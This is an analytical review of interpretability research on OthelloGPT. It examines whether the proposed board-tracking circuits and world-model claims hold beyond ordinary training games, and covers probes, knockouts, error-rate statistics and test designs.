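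The baseline should fall on games with unusually many flips, because the player who placed a disc is a worse guide to who owns it now. A tester therefore has to recalculate it for each set of games. Reporting occupied squares separately would also help, because empty squares are so easy to predict. Garg's baseline gets only 0.65 of the occupied squares right. Garg adds that a baseline with rough rules for flips would score higher. That baseline would be useful here because it would estimate how accurate local rules can be on their own, before anyone attributes those rules to the network.

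### What else could look like a failure?

A probe trained on ordinary games may fail on unusual ones even if the network still encodes the board correctly. The probe might have relied on something that usually accompanies a white disc, such as a typical surrounding pattern. To rule this out, the tester can train a second probe on some of the unfamiliar games and test it on the rest. If the second probe succeeds where the first failed, the network still encodes the board, but in a different form. This change may matter because later neurons might also rely on the old form. Editing along the second probe's directions would show whether the model uses the new form.

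Garg gives an example from outside Othello in which a lower raw score didn't mean a worse representation. He trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, and on unfamiliar data the probe's R² (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest possible R² had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe closed 78 per cent of the gap on familiar data and 82 per cent on unfamiliar data. A fall in the highest possible score can't explain a lower score on legal Othello games, because the moves always determine the board exactly.

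A backup circuit can make a correct explanation look wrong. If the tester knocks out the named heads and the model still tracks the board, other heads may have taken over. To check for this, the tester can measure the named heads' contribution in the undisturbed run, then search for components whose contribution grows after the knockout. If the named heads track the board in the undisturbed run and others replace them only after the knockout, the explanation correctly describes how the model normally works.

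If components outside the circuit already compute the board state in unfamiliar games, the circuit doesn't cover those games. A good overall score won't reveal this. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions with questions about which object was in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the whole model, it scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the mixed circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms. An Othello circuit extracted from all kinds of flips together might also combine different mechanisms, and searching for a circuit separately in each kind would show whether it does.

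Knockouts can also create a false success. On sentences with both names repeated, the isolated GPT-2 circuit scored 1.3 times as high as the whole model, and 2.6 times as high when Mary appeared a third time. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout, which had cut the routes from every word except the second "John" to the heads that detect repeats. The circuit could therefore only suppress "John", which happened to be the wrong answer. They found the artefact by comparing each head's behaviour in the isolated circuit with its behaviour in the intact model.

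Untrained position embeddings can also cause errors. The network marks each place in the move list with a learned vector, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game stay more or less random, so errors there may have nothing to do with the board. In chess, a tester can check for this by reaching the same board position by a short route and a long one and comparing the results. This is impossible in Othello, because every move adds a disc, so the same board always comes at the same move number. A tester can instead train one model on shortened games and another on full ones, then compare them on the same late board positions.

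Tests need to control for move number even when the sequences are no longer than those in training, because Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond more to the move number than to the moves played. When Cao and colleagues studied single flips, they took 40 examples at each of 25 move numbers and compared each one with another legal move, from the same position, that did not flip the disc.

After an illegal move, the rules define no correct answer. The tester can write down several reasonable conventions in advance and count a prediction as an error only if it is wrong under all of them. Forfeited turns are easier because replaying the game always shows whose turn it is. Cao and colleagues use this method instead of counting odd and even moves. They also replace a move with two legal alternatives, which shows how much the model's internal state changes without an illegal move.

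The last possible cause of an apparent failure is the threshold for counting a move as legal according to the model. The random-play model spreads its probability over all the legal moves, so each should get about 20 per cent when there are five and about 5 per cent when there are twenty. A fixed threshold of 6 per cent would make the model look wrong on all twenty. A championship model might give a legal move a low probability just because the move is bad. Balogh and Jelasity criticise the sequence metrics of Vafa and colleagues for needing a threshold of this kind, and count only whether the top prediction is illegal. This avoids the problem but ignores illegal moves that come a close second. A tester who wants to include them can report results over a range of thresholds, and set each one using ordinary positions with the same number of legal moves.

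### How many positions are enough?

OthelloGPT's reported error rate on random games is 0.01 per cent, so a small test can easily miss a large increase. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 unfamiliar positions and finds no illegal predictions. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the test therefore rules out only error rates above about 0.3 per cent, which is thirty times the reported rate.

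| Error rate per position | Chance of no errors in 1,000 positions | Chance of at least one error in 59 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 5.7% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 45% |

If the error rate rose tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, a test of 1,000 positions would still show no errors more than a third of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 positions without an error. Predictions of higher error rates can be tested with far fewer positions. If a local-rules account predicted errors on 5 per cent of positions with a certain unbracketed line, 100 correct answers out of 100 would be strong evidence against it, since the chance of that result would be only 0.6 per cent.

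These calculations assume that positions are independent, but a thousand positions could come from just 17 games, and a network that gets one disc wrong may repeat the mistake for several moves. Resampling whole games, as Garg does for his probe results, gives a more realistic margin of error. Changing the random seed doesn't guarantee new evidence. Cao and colleagues found that it replaced about 80 per cent of their games, but the new games still came from the same small part of the data file.

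The last column of the table uses 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one error in n moves. This chance grows with n, so results for whole games look much worse than results for single moves. Cao and colleagues had OthelloGPT generate 1,000 games, and 885 were legal throughout. With 58 generated moves per game, this corresponds to an error rate of about 0.21 per cent per move, some twenty times the reported figure. The reported figure counts only the model's top prediction, whereas Cao and colleagues sampled each move from the model's probabilities, which occasionally produced an unlikely illegal move.

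Even the error rate for top predictions on ordinary games isn't settled. Garg found 34 illegal top predictions in 58,992 positions from ordinary random games, or 0.06 per cent, while the published rate of 0.01 per cent would give about six. Forfeited turns may explain part of the difference. After a forfeit, the top prediction was legal 98.67 per cent of the time, so the error rate was more than twenty times the average. (That most of these predictions were legal also suggests that the model usually detects the forfeit, though the move list doesn't mark it.) A tester who compared unfamiliar games with the published rate could therefore find a sixfold increase in errors even if the model did no worse than on ordinary games. To avoid this, both kinds of game need to be tested with the same code.

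### Narrowing the claim after a failure

When a circuit fails on some games, its proponents can say that it was never meant to cover them. This is sometimes fair, because researchers often find a circuit on a narrow set of inputs, and the network may use a different method on others. Results from Rai and colleagues suggest that narrow circuits are normal. On the box questions, a circuit found by asking about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

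If a claim is narrowed after a failed prediction, a tester has to be able to recognise the new boundary without knowing whether the model made an error. The claim can therefore be limited to "flips of up to five discs", but not to "flips that the circuit gets right". The narrower claim should then predict something on new games, such as a sharp change in which neurons respond when the sixth disc is added. The games that prompted the change can't also confirm it. The original failure still counts against the original claim, so if the A4 rule failed on unbracketed lines, the claim that it holds "across all games" would be false.

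Narrowing can also have little effect on results from ordinary games, which makes it tempting. Six-disc flips make up so few of the possible line flips that a circuit excluding them would look almost complete in any ordinary test. After several such exclusions, it may be hard to tell a general flip rule with exceptions from a collection of local rules.

A boundary is harder to justify if the same components work on both sides of it. This weakens the case for restricting the GPT-2 algorithm to sentences where only one name appears twice. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original components again, with 92 per cent overlap in the connections for one type of altered sentence and 85 per cent for the other. If the same heads handle the original and altered sentences, "remove the repeated names" is probably an incomplete description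 of what they do on the original sentences too.

Proponents can also give up the part of an explanation that failed and keep the rest. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes one account of how attention copies disc colours from earlier moves and another of how the MLP layers decide which discs flip. It disproves the MLP account and keeps the attention account, though it calls the latter a rough approximation.

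## Do the circuits found so far hold beyond the games they were found in?

Researchers found most of the proposed circuits by tracing one move in one game, then checking the result on ordinary random games. None of the work described below tested a circuit on games chosen to differ from the training data. The best evidence so far comes from ordinary games that contain situations where a circuit should go wrong.

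This section uses the researchers' notation. The letters A to H stand for rows, starting at the top, and the numbers 0 to 7 stand for columns. A4 is therefore on the top edge (the Federation calls it E1), and the centre squares are D3, D4, E3 and E4. Layers are also numbered from 0, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in the second layer, and head 0.2 is an attention head in the first.

### Which squares are empty?

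The simplest circuit, from Lin and colleagues, tracks which squares are occupied. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces it for a move to B3. One neuron in the first layer fires only when someone has just played B3, and it lowers the probe's score for "B3 is empty". Each of the other playable squares appears to have its own such neuron. These neurons respond only to the latest move, so the model relies on attention for earlier ones. Head 0.2 passes on the square played one move ago, and head 0.3 passes on the square played two moves ago.

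Lin and colleagues checked this on a fixed set of 50 games, although for some steps they looked at plots for only 20. For moves further back, they found heads that attend to every second earlier move and could carry the same signal, but did not check whether the heads do. They also measured what each component contributes without disabling any, so another mechanism may have the same effect.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, disabled something similar in a smaller network trained on a 6×6 board. Zhang split the network's activity into features that are each active only in a few situations. One was active as long as nobody had played on square 19. Switching it off at a single move cut the probability of square 19 from 40.5 to 21.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses the feature, but all of Zhang's interventions were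 in one 32-move game.

This circuit should work even when a player forfeits a turn, because the heads for odd and even moves both write "not empty". If the circuit fails anywhere, it is probably on squares filled many moves earlier, which Lin and colleagues did not check.

### The A4 rule

The A4 rule is the most precisely described part of any proposed circuit for who owns a disc. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts from the sixth move of one game, A4. The probe gave no clear classification of C4 after layer 0, but correctly classified it as "theirs" after layer 1. The neuron L1N421 supplied about 37 per cent of this change, and about 60 per cent of its activity came from A4 having just been played. The rule therefore explains 20 to 25 per cent of the change for one disc at one move. Two other neurons, which also push discs in this column towards "theirs", supplied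 roughly another 30 per cent.

L1N421 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied. D4 needs no check because it is a centre square, which is never empty. If B4 is empty, another neuron, L0N377, fires and keeps L1N421 from firing. If B4 has been played, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry a signal that keeps L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire. A similar mechanism presumably checks C4, but the note doesn't trace it.

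Across the same 50 games, L1N421 fired whenever someone played A4, except in the six games where B4 or C4 was still empty. In seven of the other games it should not have fired, because B4 or C4 was "mine" after the move.

These seven games are a small test of an unbracketed line. A capture down the column always leaves both B4 and C4 with the player who has just moved, so A4 must have been legal along some other line in all seven. The probe eventually read all nine affected discs correctly, settling on the right owner after layer 1 for one disc, layer 3 for five and layer 4 for three.

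This fits the claim that L1N421 makes mistakes and later layers correct them, but doesn't establish it. The note says that the model takes longer to settle in these games, but gives no figures for similar discs in games where the neuron is inactive or correct. Two of the discs already read "theirs" after layer 0, before L1N421 had acted. Layer 1 then lowered the probe's confidence in "theirs", even though the neuron was pushing toward it. The probe had also been trained on layer 6, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so some of its early readings may be wrong for that reason alone. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out games in which only D4 was "mine".

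The games weren't unusual either. If 7 in 50 is typical, nearly three million of the 20 million training games contained a misfire of this kind, so the later layers had many examples from which to learn a correction. Their success in these games is therefore little evidence of how well they would correct misfires on rare boards.

The neuron L1N421 responds to which squares are occupied, and in those seven games it fired although no disc in the column was flanked. Cao and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they describe it as part of a flanking-rule circuit that fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs.

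Lin and colleagues also report that the rule doesn't carry over to shifted squares. We would expect this from local rules, but they don't describe how they checked it, and even a general flip rule needs separate neurons for each part of the board. Column 3 would be the fairest comparison because it mirrors column 4, and random games should be symmetric between the two apart from the colours of the starting discs. If the network had no neuron like L1N421 for column 3, differences in frequency would be unlikely to explain its absence.

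### Neurons that recognise legal moves

More evidence for local rules comes from later in the network, where neurons compute legal moves from the board state. Lin and colleagues use the term "pattern" for a line of discs that makes a move legal. Using 60,000 board states, they found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns making one move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of 1,036 patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 per cent when they lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that respond to more than one move.

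The total of 1,036 patterns appears to include 76 for moves to the four centre squares, which are full from the start. If the neurons cover none of these 76, they handle about 81 per cent of the 960 patterns that can matter in a game.

But a neuron can have a high F1 score for a group of patterns and still miss a rare one every time. A neuron with no false positives needs to detect only about 98 per cent of the group's cases to score above 0.99, so it could miss every case of a pattern that makes up 1 per cent of them. Long lines are the most likely to be missed this way. Lin and colleagues don't say which patterns fall in the uncovered quarter, so these may also be mostly rare ones.

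Knocking out these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the matching move's probability by 1.5 per cent, but changed the probabilities for other squares by only 0.03 per cent. The neurons therefore have some influence on the right move. But the fall is small, which suggests that other neurons also contribute, and those might be the ones that matter on an unusual board.

Singh and colleagues used 6,000 games to derive decision trees that describe nearly half the neurons in layer 5 well. Replacing the well-described neurons across whole layers with their trees left legal-move accuracy high, whereas removing those neurons made it drop sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons do on ordinary games.

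In a finer test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares and knocked out the neurons whose trees matched one of them. They then used 500 games to compare positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other pattern did. The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block, where the effect was clearer.

| Result of the knockout | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
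|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Move left with under 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Move left with under 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern that their trees describe. Still, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting it. Each pattern covered just three squares, the shortest line in Othello, so the move would capture a single disc. The result doesn't show whether the same neurons handle a line of five or six.

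A tree may also describe when a neuron fires without explaining what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 has just been flipped", only two pushed G2 towards "theirs". The other two did something else related to G2.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

A second group of proposals concerns how attention helps to build the board state that legal-move neurons depend on. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) illustrates, on a sample game, the heads that attend to only one player's moves. Jim Maar built on this finding in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) with his Previous Color Circuit. He proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc.

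In one of his examples, by move 18 the network wrongly represents D3 as white, although Black flipped it at move 16. At the next move, attention in layer 1 draws on several earlier moves at once, and the strong signal from move 16 corrects the colour.

Maar tested this on 64,000 games. He kept only the signals for "mine", "yours" and "flipped" and an average background in the input to each attention layer, then compared the output with that of the intact layer. The two outputs agreed on the owner of an occupied square 81.8 per cent of the time. For some combinations of layer, move number and square, agreement reached 97 per cent. With the "flipped" signal alone, agreement was still 76.8 per cent.

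This tests a named mechanism on a large sample, which is rare in this field. The score measures how well the simplified circuit imitates the real attention layer, not how often either has the right colour. Maar broke the results down by layer, move number and distance from the edge, but not by how often a disc had flipped.

The circuit suggests that discs that flip repeatedly within a few moves should be misread more often in the early layers. The heads' attention patterns barely change from one game to another, so a head can't pick out the move on which a particular disc last flipped and has to add up signals from several moves. Suppose that the latest move has a weight of 0.4 and the one before it 0.3, and that only flips count. A disc that flipped only on the latest move gets a signal of 0.4 for its true colour. If it flipped on both moves, the two signals point to opposite colours and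 only 0.1 is left. The total still favours the true colour, because flips alternate and the most recent one has the largest weight, but a small error elsewhere could reverse the result. Maar didn't test whether these discs are misread more often.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar copying mechanism in a different Othello network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. At move 8 of a randomly chosen game, one head in the third layer copied colours from the current player's earlier move, and another copied them from the opponent's. The three strongest contributions made up only a small part of the total signal, although most of the rest carried much the same information. He, Ge and colleagues suggest that attention may bring in outdated colours, that newer information usually outweighs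 them, and that the model makes mistakes when it doesn't.

He and colleagues also traced how the second layer recognised that C3 had flipped. It combined three signals from attention, one for each of the last three moves, which lay on a line through C3. First-layer attention carries information about who played on a square but not about whether the disc has flipped since. The circuit should therefore make mistakes when the disc at the end of a line has changed colour. He and colleagues make no claim beyond the inputs they examined, and positions of this kind would be a simple way to test whether the circuit works more widely.

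### A flip theory that failed

Besides the copying of old colours, some component has to determine which discs the new move flips. Maar suspected that individual neurons do this, each detecting a capture defined by its end disc, its direction and the number of discs flipped. He had seen one neuron in layer 1 that appeared to detect the capture of D3 in his example, and other neurons had weights that looked similar.

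He matched neurons to captures by comparing each neuron's average activity with and without each capture over 10,000 games. Then, for a given move, he kept only the neurons matched to that move's captures and set all the others to their average activity. If the theory were right, the probe should have found the same flips as in the intact network. But the selected neurons did no better than a baseline in which every neuron was set to its average, except in the later layers, where the method left many neurons untouched.

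This is the only case described here in which a clear prediction from a proposed circuit failed, and it did so on ordinary games. Maar takes it as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. He adds that he tried only one set of rules, checked only one example thoroughly and may have made a programming error.

The failure counts less against the A4 rule than against Maar's theory. His neurons were supposed to respond to the whole line, including the disc at the far end, and so always be right, whereas L1N421 does not respond to the far end and is often wrong. A network built from many inaccurate rules that correct one another would probably fail Maar's test too, because keeping only the neurons that match the true capture would remove the corrections.

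### A proposed test of the A4 rule

A test based on the seven misfires could distinguish the A4 rule from a general flip rule, but the researchers discussed here have not run it. It would use legal games in which A4 captures only along another line while B4 and C4 are occupied, and B4, C4 or D4 still belongs to the player about to move. At the rate found in the 50 games, about 140 of 1,000 random games should meet these conditions.

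A short example is C3, C4, E5, C2, B3, E2, B4, A4, with White making the last move. These are the occupied squares afterwards:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | White | |
| B | | White | Black | |
| C | White | Black | Black | |
| D | | White | Black | |
| E | White | Black | Black | Black |

White's move flips B3, on the diagonal between A4 and C2. It flips nothing in column 4 because the line of black discs from B4 to E4 ends at an empty square, F4. Black moves next, so B4, C4 and D4 are "mine", but L1N421 should push them away from "mine".

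White could have played A3 instead. That would flip B3 and C3 and also leave column 4 alone, so the three discs have the same owner after either move. The tester can measure how much more strongly the probe reads "theirs" after A4 than after A3. The tester needs this kind of comparison because the early layers are unreliable even on ordinary games. When Nanda and colleagues probed for the discs that the last move had flipped, the F1 score was only 75 per cent after the first layer and reached 97 per cent only after six.

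| Layer | A4 rule with later corrections | General flip rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The neuron for A4 fires and L0N377 stays silent. The three discs read much the same after A4 and A3 | The three discs read much the same after A4 and A3 |
| 1 | L1N421 fires. All three discs move further towards "theirs" after A4 than after A3 | No extra movement after A4, if the copied colours are right |
| 2 to 4 | The network reverses the error, so the discs settle on "mine" later after A4 | The discs settle equally fast after both moves |
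| 5 to 7 | The board and the predicted moves are correct | The same |

The sequence-memory account makes no prediction about these neurons. The other two accounts' predictions differ only in layers 1 to 4, unless the error persists to the end. In that case, four of Black's eight legal moves (A2, B2, D2 and F1) would look illegal, and two illegal moves (A5 and C5) would look legal.

The tester should train a separate probe for each layer and choose positions in which the colours of B4, C4 and D4 affect the next legal moves. Rofin and colleagues found that networks represent discs less well when their colours don't affect those moves, which could make the readings differ for reasons unrelated to the A4 rule. In the example, changing any one of the three discs would change the legal moves after both A4 and A3.

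Outdated colours are a more serious problem. E4 was white at the start of the game and turned black at move 3. If the network still represented E4 as white in layer 1, a correct flip rule would treat it as the white disc at the far end of the column and wrongly flip B4, C4 and D4. To avoid this, the tester can discard games in which the probe misreads the far end after layer 0.

Knocking out L1N421 would also help distinguish the A4 rule from a general flip rule. If the A4 rule is right, the knockout should make the network slower to find the correct owners when the column really is captured, and faster when it isn't. A general flip rule gives no reason to expect these opposite effects. Removing a component could plausibly improve a prediction, since switching off a single feature at move 3 in one of Zhang's experiments raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1 to 91.4 per cent.

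This would test the circuit only on fairly ordinary games, so the tester should then repeat the comparison on rarer boards, such as those where the opponent's discs fill the column from B4 to H4. L1N421 should fire as it does on common boards, because its firing depends only on B4 and C4. If later layers learned their corrections from common positions, the error should last longer as the boards become rarer and eventually affect the predicted moves. Under a general flip rule, this trend should not appear, as long as the copied colours remain equally accurate.

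## Do models cope with openings unlike those they were trained on?

Most experiments with unfamiliar games have tested whole models rather than specific circuits. The experiments in this section measure which moves a model predicts after openings that were rare or absent in its training games.

### A first move the model had never seen

In the earliest of these tests, Li and colleagues withheld C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. They trained a new copy of OthelloGPT on 20 million random games that began with D6, E3 or F4, the other three. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent, against 0.01 per cent for the full random-play model.

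These figures are too coarse to show whether withholding C5 games from training raised the error rate. Because the figures are rounded, the true rates could be almost equal or differ by a factor of five. Li and colleagues write that the model had seen none of the test sequences, which suggests that they tested it only on games beginning with C5. If they used the ordinary validation games, about a quarter of which begin with C5, the error rate on that quarter could be about 0.05 per cent, which would still be very low.

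The model's error rate is low enough to show that its top reply to C5 was legal. The model has only that one move to go on, so its top reply is the same in every game that begins with C5. If that reply were illegal, at least one of the model's 59 predictions in each of those games would be wrong. The error rate would then be at least 1.7 per cent if every test game began with C5, or 0.4 per cent if only a quarter did.

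This is hard to explain by memory of whole sequences. White can answer C5 at C4, C6 or E6. The same three replies are legal after D6, but after E3 or F4 the legal replies are D3, F3 and F5. White's first move was therefore D3, F3 or F5 in two thirds of the new training games. A model that responded to the unfamiliar C5 with White's most common first moves would have picked one of these three, which are all illegal after C5.

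More flexible kinds of memory are harder to rule out, because C5 games soon resemble training games. The sequences "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" lead to the same board, and from then on the C5 game can continue exactly as a training game might.

The test does not rule out local rules either, because games that begin with the other three openings use the same squares and lines. Players in those games still move to C5 later and flip discs along every line through it.

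An experimenter could distinguish local rules from a general flip rule by withholding a line of flips from the training data instead of a first move. For example, the data could exclude every game in which a player flips six discs along the top edge but include shorter flips there. If the network learned local rules, it should make errors on the six-disc flip, because no training game required a rule for it, whereas with a general rule it should make few errors or none.

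The board's symmetry would also allow a better control for the C5 test. Every game that begins with C5 has an equally difficult mirror image that begins with D6, so comparing the retrained model's error rates on such pairs would isolate the effect of the missing opening.

### Why does the championship model make more errors?

The championship model's error rate of 5.17 per cent is about 500 times the random-play model's. But Li and colleagues tested each model on the kind of game it was trained on. The championship training set is far smaller than the random-play set, its players choose moves for strategic reasons, and its games cover a narrow range of positions.

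The shortage of games explains much of the gap. The GPT-2 that Yuan and Søgaard trained from scratch had an error rate of 13.6 per cent with 200,000 random games and 5.6 per cent with the full championship training set of about 120,000 games. With 20,000 games of each kind, all seven of their architectures made fewer errors on championship games (4.8 to 17.7 per cent) than on random ones (23.7 to 37.8 per cent).

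With equal numbers of training games, strategic play makes legal moves easier to predict, at least when the model is tested on games of the same kind. This is probably because strong players consider only a few of the legal moves. A model that learns which moves they favour will usually predict a legal one, even if it hasn't learned which other moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on high-quality games gives a model no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, because neither appears in those games.

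Narrow coverage doesn't show up in these figures, because the test games are just as narrow as the training games. To measure its effect, an experimenter could train one model on 112,000 random games and another on 112,000 championship games, then test both models on both kinds. (Balogh and Jelasity matched the numbers in this way for chess, with 500,000 games of each kind.)

Yuan and Søgaard also had their models predict two moves in a row. The error rate rose from 5.6 to 28.1 per cent for GPT-2 trained on championship games, and from under 0.1 to 5.2 per cent for GPT-2 trained on random games. The second rise is larger than two nearly faultless predictions should produce, so the procedure itself may add errors. The results are therefore only weak evidence that models trained on championship games do worse with unexpected positions.

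The championship model does seem to represent the board to some extent. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares at the model's best layer, compared with 1.7 per cent for the random-play model and about 25 per cent for an untrained one. They also edited the represented discs one at a time to see which affected the top move. In their examples from the random-play model, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other discs mattered too, as we would expect if it used the board to choose good moves. This is evidence against the championship model relying only on remembered sequences.

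### Why a legal next move can mislead

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can almost always predict a legal next move without representing anything about the board. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

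A model that tracks the board incorrectly is more likely to make an illegal move in Othello, because most squares are illegal at any time and the legal ones change with every move. Still, two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and a model that confused them would not make an illegal move until later in the game.

Vafa and colleagues' compression test takes two move sequences that lead to the same board, such as "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5". The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. They have the model generate 30 continuations after one sequence, each running to the end of the game, and check whether it also accepts every move in them after the other sequence. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of zero.

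The distinction test takes two different boards with the same number of moves played. Some continuations are legal from only one of the boards. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the sequence leading to the board where they are legal. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

The two tests catch opposite faults. The Connect-4 model treats all boards alike, so it would pass every compression test, but its recall is zero. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two models that Li and colleagues had trained, using 1,000 samples for each test:

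| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random-play | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-play model's compression score is better than it looks. After a pair of short openings, about 50 moves remain, so 30 continuations involve roughly 1,500 comparisons. If these were independent, a score of 0.98 would imply about one disagreement in 74,000.

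By the same arithmetic, a model that disagreed in just one comparison out of 200 would pass fewer than one pair in a thousand. The championship model's score of zero therefore shows that the model is not fully consistent, but we can't tell from it whether the inconsistency is slight or severe.

The test boards also put the championship model at a disadvantage. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and chose boards that at least two of them had reached. A thousand games form about 500,000 pairs, and there are 1.7 million possible boards after nine moves, so nearly all the shared boards must come from the first eight moves or so. These openings were ordinary for the random-play model, but the championship model was trained on games by strong players, who avoid many of them.

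### Same moves, but the same board?

A high compression score shows that a model predicts the same moves after two routes to a board, but not that it represents the same board both times. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in networks trained on 20 million Othello games. They randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small number of labelled sequences, and checked how the networks labelled new ones.

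If a network represents a position as a board, it should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and one with no previous Othello training scored 0.71. They scored 0.62 and 0.84, respectively, on giving different boards different labels. All five architectures gave more similar labels to different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer) to output the board itself, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

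This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that networks represent discs less well when their colour doesn't affect the next move. It is also consistent with the high accuracy of linear probes on the random-play model, because further training may draw on whatever information is easiest to use, even if the full board is available. But it is a reason to test pairs of boards that have the same legal moves and differ only in discs whose colour doesn't affect the next move, because a circuit that represents those discs wrongly would pass any test based on the next move alone.

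### How much depends on the 1 per cent threshold?

In their Othello tests, Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1 per cent. This threshold suits the model trained on random play, because an even split over at most 60 squares gives each legal move at least about 1.7 per cent.

For the championship model, a fixed threshold can misclassify bad moves as illegal. The true continuations in the distinction test come from random legal play, so they contain many moves that strong players would avoid. The test counts a move as rejected whenever the model gives it less than 1 per cent, so recall would be low even if the model distinguished legal from illegal moves perfectly. In the compression test, a weak move might get 1.1 per cent after one sequence and 0.9 per cent after the other, and the pair would fail because of this tiny difference.

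Precision is a fairer measure, because it starts from continuations that the model accepts. Even so, a legal move that falls just below the threshold after one of the two sequences can count as a false distinction. The score of 0.65 is therefore probably a little too low.

Vafa and colleagues examined the effect of the threshold with models trained on driving directions in Manhattan rather than on Othello. For a model trained on random routes, the results were:

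| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold made all the scores high, which supports the conclusion that the model had not learned the street map. But the compression score alone could take almost any value, depending on the threshold. The Othello championship model's score of zero might also change considerably at a lower threshold.

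To check whether the championship model recognises a board, a tester could use a probe instead of move probabilities. The probe would read the board from the residual stream after each of the two sequences, and the tester would compare the readings. If the readings match but the accepted moves differ, the fault lies in how the model chooses moves, not in the circuit that tracks the board.

### Forcing the model off its own path

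Vafa and colleagues also tested both models with detours. Each time the model chose a move in a game, there was a certain probability that they replaced it with another legal move, either a random one or the one the model ranked lowest. They counted the games in which every move was legal. The standard errors suggest that each result is based on about 100 games.

| Chance of replacing each move | Random-play model: random / lowest-ranked detours | Championship model: random / lowest-ranked detours | Championship model if its error rate stayed at 5.17% |
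|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% / 98% | 66% / 70% | 67% |
| 10% | 97% / 99% | 5% / 1% | 11% |
| 25% | 97% / 96% | 1% / 1% | 11% |
| 50% | 99% / 97% | 1% / 0% | 22% |

They conclude that the championship model "fails immediately". The last column, which is not from their paper, suggests a milder reading. It shows how many games would stay legal if the model made no errors before the first detour and then had its usual error rate for championship games. If p is the chance of a detour at each move, e is the error rate and t is the move number of the first detour, the share of legal games is:

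(1 − p)⁶⁰ + Σ p(1 − p)^(t−1) × [1 − (1 − p)e]^(60−t), summed over t from 1 to 60

The first term covers games without a detour. In the second term, only the model's own moves can be illegal, because detours are always legal.

When 1 per cent of moves are detours, this predicts that 67 per cent of games will stay legal, almost exactly what Vafa and colleagues found. More than half of these games contain no detour. In most of the others, an error rate of 5 per cent per move is enough to produce an illegal move before the game ends. One detour therefore seems to leave the model about as reliable as it is on games between strong players.

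The model makes illegal moves more often when its own moves are repeatedly replaced. With half the moves replaced, at most 1 per cent of games stayed legal, compared with about 22 per cent expected at the usual error rate. Even 1 per cent implies that about 15 per cent of the model's moves were illegal, three times the rate on championship games. This is good evidence that narrow training coverage matters, because the replacement moves lead to positions that strong players seldom reach.

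The 100 per cent score without detours could rest on a single game made up entirely of the model's top choices. If the model always plays its top choice from the start, as in the Manhattan version of the test, it plays the same game every time.

The random-play model was trained on games of random legal moves, so random detours resemble its training data. It averages just under 98 per cent over the eight tests with detours, or an error rate of about 0.05 per cent for each move it chose. Garg found 0.06 per cent on ordinary random games. The detours had no clear effect, but since they were little different from the training games, this success is much weaker evidence of generalisation than the championship model's failures are of that model's limits.

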